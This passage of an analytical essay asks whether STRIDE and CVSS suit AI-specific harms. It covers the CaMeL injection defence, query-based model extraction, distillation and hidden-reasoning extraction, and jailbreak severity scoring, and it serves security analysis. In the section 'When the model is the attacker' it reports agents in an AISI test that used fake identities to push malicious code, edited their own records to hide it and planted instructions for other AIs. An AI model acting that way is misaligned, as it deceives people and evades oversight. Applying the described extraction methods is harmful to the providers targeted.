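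This rule is very restrictive, because an assistant that loses its sending tool after reading an email can't reply to it. CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets the assistant do more. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to her manager.

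1. The planning model sees the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short Python program that fetches the mail, has it summarised and sends the summary to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the emails without showing them to the planning model.
3. The reading model summarises the emails. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these details against the company's security policy.

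If an email contains a hidden order to find a contract and mail it to a stranger, the reading model may follow the order, but it can only change the text of the summary, because the program has no step that searches for contracts and the email can't add one. The interpreter, rather than the model, now enforces the boundary between the employee's instructions and the stranger's text.

### Security and completed tasks

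CaMeL's first tests used AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with injections planted in the material. Narisetty and colleagues report that none of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

Other studies have confirmed CaMeL's security but found a larger loss of completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rival defence, which lets the agent look at each result before choosing its next step, completed 59. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but on four of five models it caused the largest loss of completed tasks.

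Much of the performance loss comes from writing the whole program in advance. If a search returns something unexpected, an ordinary agent can try another tool, while CaMeL can only follow the steps already in its program. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add this to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Differences in preparation and in the models used may explain why the measured losses vary so much.

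CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen, are harder to protect this way because they normally need to look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. The model's programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

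### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that the boundary can disappear when several agents work together. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetches the data, the coordinator has it summarised, and a third agent sends the message. CaMeL protects each agent separately.

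An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents correctly treat it as data. But the coordinator puts the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treats the whole request as a trusted user's instruction. The third agent sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to an outside address.

Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' successor to CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output. A parameterised query separates commands from data in a similar way. The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacks per model.

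| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent's data into another's instructions. On the maintenance benchmark, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower on average than that of separate CaMeL agents, and 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

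The test shows a large benefit only for two older models, since the fixed attacks hardly ever worked on the strongest ones. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it immune, because attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in larger tests. Multi-CaMeL's structure is a better reason than these results to expect it to resist attacks, because its protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection.

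### How far the objection reaches

Much of the objection to STRIDE and CVE records no longer applies to hijacked tool calls in a design like CaMeL. The STRIDE diagram has a boundary that ordinary code enforces, and a way past it is an ordinary software flaw. For example, CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined it. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute this finding to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). A developer could fix the flaw in a numbered version, and an analyst could score it with CVSS as usual.

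The objection still applies when untrusted text is supposed to influence the result. David C describes a recruitment system in which a candidate hides an instruction to approve his CV. CaMeL would stop that text from causing the system to send emails or open other files, but the model reading the CV still has to judge it, and the hidden instruction may change its judgement. Hidden text could likewise cause a model to write a misleading summary. CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such attacks from its aims.

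Untrusted text can also determine which of the plan's allowed steps an agent takes. Foerster and colleagues tested an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice. The plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A STRIDE analyst can classify this as spoofing, but the defence again depends partly on a model detecting the fake.

Some requests leave even the choice of action to outside text, such as a request to do all the tasks on a to-do list at a certain web address. Ma and colleagues found these the riskiest. Without a defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on these requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more precise requests. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them.

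Without such separation, the objection applies fully to the model but less to the application around it. A team can still use STRIDE to decide which tools and files to restrict, and an analyst can still use CVSS to score the damage from a particular injection. But neither method can show that a differently worded email will fail. David C suggests that the task may not be a good use for a language model if a company can't tolerate that remaining risk.

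## Model theft through permitted queries

An attacker can steal a model by copying its weights from a server, calculating some of the weights from the model's answers, or training a rival model on those answers (distillation). STRIDE and CVSS handle copied weights easily. The other two methods may need only queries that any paying customer can send, so it is harder to say which rule the attacker has broken.

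### Weights copied from a server

In a data-flow diagram, the weights file is a data store, and reading it without permission is information disclosure. If the thief logged in with an engineer's password, the analyst adds spoofing. The usual countermeasures for a valuable file apply, such as encryption and strict access rights.

CVSS works just as well for a flaw that lets a stranger download the weights over the internet. The stranger faces no special conditions and needs no account or help from a user. If the analyst rates the loss of confidentiality as High, records no other damage and leaves Scope unchanged, the flaw scores 7.5 in version 3.1, or High. NIST's analysts chose the same values for EchoLeak.

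### One layer of a production model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack to extract precise information about a commercial language model's weights by querying it. The attack recovered only the final layer, and not its exact values.

Before a model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It calculates these from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, by multiplying that list by a matrix of weights, W:

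logits = W × hidden state

The length of the hidden state, h, is the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its total size. GPT-4 had about 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while the openly released LLaMA models had widths of 4,096 to 8,192. Since all the logits come from h numbers, they can vary in only h independent ways. The attack uses this fact:

1. The attacker sends more than h random prompts and records the logits for each.
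2. The attacker puts the results in one large matrix and counts how many independent directions it contains. Rounding errors blur the count, so the researchers ranked the directions by size and looked for the sharpest drop. The number of directions before the drop is h.
3. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. The logits can't reveal W exactly, because different versions of W can produce the same answers.

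The count matched the known width, or missed it by one, for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

Commercial services didn't show customers all the logits. OpenAI's gave the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to a token's logit to make the model use it more or less often. Carlini and colleagues gave four tokens a large bias, which brought them into the top five alongside the token that was normally likeliest. A log probability is the logit minus an amount that is the same for every token in that response, so the amount cancels out:

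logit difference = difference in log probability − bias

For example, if a bias of 20 puts a token 12 above the token that normally ranks first, its true logit is 8 below that token's. Each query reveals four logits. To find only the width, h, the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens, so a width of 2,048 takes about 2,048 × 2,048 ÷ 4 queries, or a little over a million.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
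|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI, which had approved the experiment, confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers suggested, among other defences, forbidding customers from using a bias and seeing log probabilities in the same query. The attack still works without log probabilities, but costs about ten times as much.

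Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method past the final layer and no immediate practical use for that layer. But another group had found the same weakness at about the same time, so a malicious attacker could have found it too.

Under STRIDE this is information disclosure, because OpenAI kept the widths and weights secret. But a team might well miss it when considering the data flow from the service to the customer, because each log probability looks harmless and only many millions of them together reveal the layer.

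The case supports NVIDIA's view that the model performs normal inference during extraction, and that the weakness lies in the service's access control and output handling. NVIDIA blames unrestricted queries and overly detailed outputs, such as exposed logits. OpenAI and Google could fix the problem by changing what their services accepted and returned, without retraining their models.

### Distillation campaigns

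In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from the adversarial kind in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

AI companies disclosed several large campaigns in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers campaigns totaling about 190 million exchanges.

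| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | Among the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, among the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | Among the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
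| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names. The NSA, CISA and FBI make similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among the targets. OpenAI had already told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

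The number of exchanges measures a campaign's activity but doesn't show how much the rival gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure, because training on a teacher's answers sometimes makes the student worse, and using them well takes research. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected could improve a student significantly. Both may be right, since a skilled team would get more from the same data.

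Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept the exchanges for training. Some requests contained working passwords and other sensitive data, and the customers probably didn't know where this data was going. This is ordinary information disclosure, but the victims were the distilling companies' own customers.

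### Hidden reasoning

Some campaigns tried to obtain text that the provider had withheld. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is valuable for training a rival model, so providers hide it or show only a summary. They may still give the customer an encrypted copy, or a reference to the original, so that the model can continue its reasoning in a later request.

According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, attackers in July 2026 copied an OpenAI model's encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts of this kind from 4,000 users. By the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot but published no evidence.

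OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a case that is easier to analyze with STRIDE and CVSS than ordinary distillation. The attackers read confidential reasoning, which is information disclosure in STRIDE. They exploited a specific bug: the service accepted encrypted reasoning from a different conversation. OpenAI has fixed it. The report stresses that the attackers didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database, but an analyst could still score the bug in CVSS like any other leak.

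Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same method on Claude. Others asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into another language. One company sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

Providers have since made this kind of extraction much harder. In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks on hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

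### What boundary does a distiller cross?

Checking each query at a trust boundary doesn't stop distillation, because each one is acceptable on its own. Anthropic published an example prompt, similar to ones it had seen, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any customer might send that prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

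Limiting the number of queries per account wouldn't help much. The 4,000 users in OpenAI's two-day count sent an average of four prompts each. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A busy coding agent might also reach that number.

The team could instead add to the diagram a store of past queries and a process that looks for patterns across accounts. The boundary would then be a limit on each real customer, and a company that poses as thousands of customers to get around it would be spoofing. Carlini and colleagues considered such limits as a defence against their own attack, and warned that pooling everyone's queries creates a privacy risk. The store would also need its own STRIDE analysis, since it would hold a lot of customers' private text.

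Providers object to someone using the answers to train a rival model without permission. A large, repetitive total of queries is only evidence of this, since a company with a popular customer service bot could also send millions of queries a month and be a valued client. A data-flow diagram shows where the answers go, but it doesn't show what the recipient intends to do with them.

In practice, the 2026 campaigns also involved a lot of conduct that STRIDE covers well:

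- The proxy services that resold access to Claude used false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, which is spoofing.
- Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a company there that gets in through a proxy has access it isn't entitled to. This is elevation of privilege.
- A proxy also makes it easier for the company to deny that it sent the queries, which is repudiation. Anthropic had to attribute the campaigns from metadata and other indirect evidence.

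A rival in a permitted country could open an account under its own name, pay for its queries and train a competing model on the answers. STRIDE has no good category for this. An analyst could call it elevation of privilege because permission to query a model doesn't include permission to train a competitor, but by that reasoning any breach of contract would be elevation of privilege. Mauri and Damiani's redefined properties don't cover it either, because their definition of confidentiality lets a model reveal its input and output, which are all the rival needs.

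A rival may not even need an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from services that passed other people's queries to Claude. Anthropic's own data-flow diagram would therefore not show any data going to SenseTime.

In the US, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to monitor for unusual usage and to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. If a provider suspects the wrong customer, that customer pays for answers the provider has deliberately made worse and has no way of knowing. An analyst on the customer's side could reasonably list this as tampering under STRIDE.

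### Scoring extraction by a paying customer

An analyst who treats extraction as a flaw in the service might choose AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N. These values describe an attacker who works over the internet with an ordinary account, needs no action from another user and takes confidential information. Under version 3.1, this vector scores 6.5, or 4.3 if the analyst rates the loss of confidentiality as Low. Both scores are Medium. Version 4.0 gives 7.1 and 5.3 for the equivalent vectors.

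An analyst could also justify rating Privileges Required as None if anyone can open an account, or Attack Complexity as High if the attacker has to get past the provider's fraud detection.

| Version 3.1 assumptions | Confidentiality High | Confidentiality Low |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Paying customer, but an account is not a privilege | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Paying customer who must evade detection | 5.3 | 3.1 |

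The confidentiality rating is the hardest to choose. For the attack by Carlini and colleagues, Low seems right, because they got one layer and could do little with it. Theft of the hidden reasoning could be High if that reasoning is among the provider's most valuable secrets. In ordinary distillation, the attacker receives only the answers they paid for. Under a strict reading, the rating is None and the score is 0.0. An analyst who considers the secret to be the model's ability, rather than any particular answer, could choose High for the same campaign.

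None of these scores would worry a security team much. The vector that gives 4.3 is the same one VulnCheck chose for the leaked system prompt in OpsTree REMS.

### Why Microsoft's rating is higher

Microsoft's rating for model theft applies when someone infers or extracts a model's architecture or weights by using the model itself, for example when an attacker makes a "functionally equivalent copy" from its responses alone. Microsoft rates the theft as Critical if the architecture or weights are confidential, Important if they are classed as general information and Low if they are public.

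As worded, Microsoft's table could rate the $1 attack as Critical, because the width of ada was a part of its architecture that OpenAI kept secret. Yet a distillation campaign with 151 million exchanges might not count at all. Carlini and colleagues distinguish copies that match a model's performance in some area from copies that behave the same way on every input. "Functionally equivalent" seems to describe the second kind, but distillers usually want the first, such as a student that writes code as well as its teacher. Microsoft's staff would presumably use their judgement in rating either attack.

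For a full copy of a confidential model, though, the gap between Critical and 6.5 is real. The thief's use of permitted queries explains little of it, because a stranger's download of the weights from a server scores only 7.5. In CVSS 3.1, an attack that harms only confidentiality can't reach the Critical band, even if Scope is Changed.

The gap exists partly because CVSS doesn't measure commercial value. Its top rating for confidentiality is High, whether the stolen file is a small firm's customer list or a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Microsoft's table reflects value more, because its grade depends on how confidential the company considers the model.

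The two scales also serve different people. Companies mostly use CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix in the software they run. If a rival distils a hosted model, the provider bears the loss, while its customers still have their data and a working service, and have no patch to install. Microsoft wrote its table for flaws in its own AI systems, so a loss to Microsoft is a good reason for a high grade. NVIDIA's position is compatible with this, because a provider can accept that extraction isn't a flaw in the model and still treat the theft as an emergency.

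The environmental metrics in CVSS correct for some of this. The Confidentiality Requirement metric records how much a loss of confidentiality would hurt the organisation that runs the system. A provider could set it to High for a valuable model, and version 3.1 would then multiply the confidentiality weight by 1.5. The score for the paying customer's attack would rise from 6.5 to 8.3, or from 4.3 to 5.0 if the loss of confidentiality is Low. Neither new score is rated Critical, but if the account doesn't count as a privilege, the higher one becomes 9.3, which is rated Critical.

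In version 4.0 the requirement defaults to High, so a provider can lower the score for an unimportant model but can't raise it for a valuable one. In both versions the requirement only adjusts a loss that the analyst has already recorded. If the analyst rates confidentiality as None because the attacker received only the answers he paid for, the score stays at 0.0, whatever the model is worth.

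## Harms that are not breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability

Some attacks on AI systems cause harm through the model's output, without exposing or altering data or disrupting a service. Suppose a user jailbreaks a public chatbot and gets instructions for making a nerve agent. The instructions could help someone kill people, even though the user has read no private data, changed no files and left the service running for everyone else.

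### Two scores for one jailbreak

Most of the CVSS 3.1 vector is easy to fill in. The user works over the internet, faces no special conditions, and needs no account or help from anyone. With scope unchanged, that gives AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U. The analyst then has to decide what the attack damaged. If the output doesn't breach confidentiality, integrity or availability, all three impacts are None and the score is 0.0. If making the model break its developer's rules counts as a Low loss of integrity, the impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412. Adding the exploitability figure of 3.887 gives 5.299, which rounds up to 5.3.

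| Loss of integrity | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Low | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| High | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The danger of the output does not affect the CVSS score, so a jailbreak that makes the chatbot swear has the same possible scores as one that produces the nerve agent recipe. FIRST reserves High for a total loss of integrity or a change with a direct, serious consequence for the affected system. The recipe does not meet that definition, because producing it does not harm the chatbot.

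Raters differ on this choice. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had models rate eight black-box jailbreaks, and the integrity ratings split almost evenly between None, Low and High.

FIRST defines integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information" and counts it as damaged when an attacker modifies system data without permission. A jailbreak needn't modify any stored data, and the recipe may be accurate. If "veracity" is taken literally, the jailbreak is a worse breach when the recipe is wrong, although a wrong recipe is probably less dangerous. Scoring the recipe as a Low loss of confidentiality instead, because the developer meant to withhold it, also gives a CVSS score of 5.3.

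CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has published jailbreaks as a vulnerability anyway. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. One asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario inside another. The other asks it how it should not answer a request, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought the risk was greater because they worked on many services. A CVSS base score can't reflect how many services are affected. DeepSeek, one of the companies CERT/CC notified, replied that the first method was a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability.

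### Bias, false advice and self-harm

Whether other harms fit under integrity depends largely on their cause. For example, a bank's model might reject more women than men with the same finances. If an outsider caused this by altering the training data, it is tampering under STRIDE, and an analyst could reasonably rate the loss of integrity as High. If the model instead learned the pattern from accurate records of the bank's past decisions, nobody has changed anything without permission. The women are refused the same loans, but STRIDE has no category for the problem and CVSS has no impact to score.

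| Harm | Fits integrity | Doesn't fit without stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | An outsider alters the training data | The model learns from biased past decisions |
| False advice | A stranger edits a page that a health chatbot quotes | The chatbot invents a drug dose |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Hidden text on a web page turns an assistant against its user | The chatbot agrees with a distressed user's own suggestions |

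False advice is the easiest of the three harms to count as a loss of integrity, since an invented drug dose is neither trustworthy nor true. But language models make many mistakes, and an analyst who counts the invented dose has no clear reason to exclude a wrong release date for a film. Both might receive a CVSS score of 5.3. The integrity rating would also become less useful to administrators, who now take a loss of integrity to mean that an attacker can change something.

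A chatbot that encourages a user to harm themselves is harder to fit into these categories. Its reply may contain no false statement, and the only person typing is the victim. An analyst could still call the reply a failure of the chatbot's intended behaviour, but would then have to name the user as the attacker to complete the CVSS vector.

OWASP's formula for agents doesn't solve the problem. Taken literally, it would raise a base score of 0.0 to 6.3 for an agent whose factors add up to 6.5, regardless of what the agent had written.

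### When the model is the attacker

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), although nobody had told them to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

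In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI thinks the agent was simply trying to complete the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led it to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the test can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. It is unclear whether the agent knew its targets were real.

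A few days before AISI's announcement, Anthropic reported three other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), those models reached the internet because of a misconfigured test environment.

STRIDE works well for the open-source project. Its maintainers face spoofing (the fake identities), tampering (the malicious code) and repudiation (the edited activity), and they can defend against all three without knowing whether a person or a model controls an account.

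STRIDE works less well for AISI, which ran the agent. A team that treats the model as untrusted would draw a boundary between the agent and the internet, and might restrict what crosses it. But in STRIDE-per-element, the maintainer is an outside person, so the team would ask only whether someone could impersonate him (spoofing) or whether he could deny an action (repudiation), not whether its own agent might deceive him.

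CVSS has nothing obvious to score on either side, because the project's review process worked and AISI's open internet connection was deliberate. The exploitability metrics all describe what an attacker needs, so the analyst would have to treat the agent as the attacker and then find a flaw that it exploited. The one possible route to an ordinary score was through the instructions that the agent also planted for other AI systems to find and execute. If another company's coding assistant had followed them, an analyst could have scored that assistant's flaw like any other prompt injection.

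Treating the model as an adversary therefore lets STRIDE and CVSS cover some harms that no human attacker intended. It helps little with the bank's biased model, which stays within its permissions and performs the task the bank uses it for.

### What the Safety metric covers

CVSS 4.0 has an optional Safety metric, but it covers only physical injury. FIRST takes the metric's categories from IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems.

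| IEC 61508 category | Consequence | Value of the Safety metric |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | More than one death | Present |
| Critical | One death | Present |
| Marginal | Major injuries to one or more people | Present |
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst | Negligible |

A flaw that could break one person's leg and a flaw that could kill a hundred people both get Present.

The metric doesn't change the score because FIRST leaves customers to decide how much weight to give it. This makes some sense, since the same software may run in an office or a hospital, and its vendor may not know which. FIRST also warns that a missing value doesn't mean a flaw is safe.

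The environmental version of Safety, which does affect a customer's score, is the rating above High for damage to the integrity or availability of subsequent systems. FIRST intends it for technical vulnerabilities that also affect the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system. The nerve agent jailbreak meets that condition only if the analyst classifies it as a loss of integrity. The injury must also be predictable, which is debatable when the injury depends on what the user does with the recipe months later.

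SSVC, the decision-tree method from Carnegie Mellon, has a much wider definition of safety. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* includes financial, environmental and psychological harm, and the most severe harm determines the level. It rates widespread emotional harm that calls for therapy as Marginal, along with losses likely to bankrupt several people. It rates destabilising an election system as Critical.

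SSVC, a security tool, can therefore rank harms that don't involve stolen or altered data. But it rates the effects of a vulnerability, so someone must first decide that the biased model has a vulnerability. Its thresholds are also high for the harms a chatbot might cause. It rates a death as Critical, but emotional harm to one user doesn't meet even the psychological threshold for Negligible, which requires harm to several people.

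### Separate rules for content

Microsoft's severity table doesn't cover harmful content. Microsoft lists 11 kinds of such content, including hate speech, self-harm, election misinformation, unfair treatment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff decide only whether a report is in scope for investigation. They consider how detailed the model's response is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. Weapons content counts only if it includes information that isn't readily available to the public.

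These criteria deal with the danger of the output, which CVSS doesn't measure. The nerve agent recipe would be in scope if it went beyond public sources, but probably not if it were copied from an encyclopedia article. But Microsoft's list has no severity ratings, so it doesn't show whether that recipe is more urgent than a racial slur, which may also be in scope.

The list doesn't require an attacker, because Microsoft says that harmful content may result from malfunctions as well as malicious use. Its fairness category would fit a biased lending model. But its two misinformation categories require an intent to deceive or mislead, so a chatbot's accidental error about a polling date doesn't clearly fit either.

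Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, uses CVSS to rate security findings and a separate table, agreed with each customer, to rate safety findings (Barlow, 2026, *Beyond CVSS*). If a prompt injection makes a shop's chatbot reveal someone else's order, the analyst rates it with CVSS. If the chatbot produces hateful language, the severity depends on the type of harm, the audience, the exposure and the customer's worst-case scenario. Hateful text in an advertisement for a children's book would rate higher than the same text on an internal page.

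Barlow would reward researchers for the harm and how repeatable it is, rather than for how clever the jailbreak is. This is sensible, because a crude prompt that anyone can copy may be more dangerous than an ingenious one. However, Intigriti's table is meant to reflect the harm a finding would have caused the customer. That works for damage to a brand, but the victims of a nerve agent may have no connection with the company whose chatbot explained how to make it. Customer-specific tables also make it hard to compare one company's High with another's. Intigriti sells this service, and Barlow gives no results from using it.

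A fixed severity scale can also fail to cover harms outside confidentiality, integrity and availability. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, rates "content manipulation" as High for every customer. Its example is an attacker who poisons training data so that a model later writes malicious code for web pages. That is an ordinary loss of integrity, and the rating is little help in assessing a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

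### Which reports vendors accept

Companies' disclosure policies tell outside researchers which problems they may report. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, and the study counted how often those policies put each type of problem in or out of scope.

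| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Although the numbers are small, they clearly show that vendors accept reports of familiar breaches and often reject reports about the content of a model's output. The acceptance rate for reports of harmful content may be even lower than the table suggests, because "harmful or insecure output" can include output that attacks other software.

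Eight vendors justified the exclusion by saying that such problems had no demonstrable impact, and seven by saying that the model was behaving as expected. Google objected that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Google's first objection is fair for rude language but not for weapons instructions, which put people outside the session at risk.

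Vendors may accept reports of flaws that their policies don't mention. Piao and colleagues note that the makers of the coding tool Cursor have fixed a prompt injection flaw, although their policy doesn't mention AI. Some vendors also take content reports through another channel, usually without a reward.

The researchers compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors, from a public database that runs to the end of 2024. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the database relies heavily on news coverage, which favours misinformation, and companies may fix security flaws quietly.

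The study covers policies up to August 2025, and two large vendors have since announced new programmes. In October 2025 Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws that excludes jailbreaks. Google said that such a programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek. Google still encourages people to report these issues.

OpenAI opened a separate safety bounty in March 2026. It excludes jailbreaks but covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if a researcher can show "plausible and material harm". Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI may also reward flaws that directly harm users, case by case, if there is a practical fix. OpenAI runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Its rules could therefore cover an incident like AISI's, which a scale for harmful text would miss.

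### A separate scale or no scale

The case for leaving these harms out of security tools is that the tools work because they are narrow. An administrator who sees a High CVSS score knows that an attacker can read, change or disable something, and can usually look for a patch. A score that also covered offensive jokes and biased decisions would be less informative. Piao and colleagues add a comparison with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of abusive messages. On this view, AI has raised expectations about preventing harm but hasn't changed what a security vulnerability is.

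The comparison with a spell-checker is weaker for a model that supplies the dangerous content itself, such as a missing step in a recipe for a nerve agent. Companies that receive such reports also have to decide which to deal with first, and they can't do that just by marking reports "in scope". This is a good argument for a severity scale, but not for making the scale part of CVSS.

A single scale for all these harms may be too ambitious, because people disagree about how to compare a biased lending model with a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Intigriti avoids this disagreement by letting each customer decide. A shared scale seems more feasible and necessary for weapons instructions, since the danger to the public doesn't depend on which company's chatbot gave the answer. Microsoft's criteria of depth and public availability would be a reasonable start.

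Until such a scale exists, an analyst who thinks a jailbreak doesn't breach confidentiality, integrity or availability would do better to publish no CVSS score than a score of 0.0. FIRST labels 0.0 "None", and a team that sorts its reports by score would put the report on the nerve agent recipe at the bottom.
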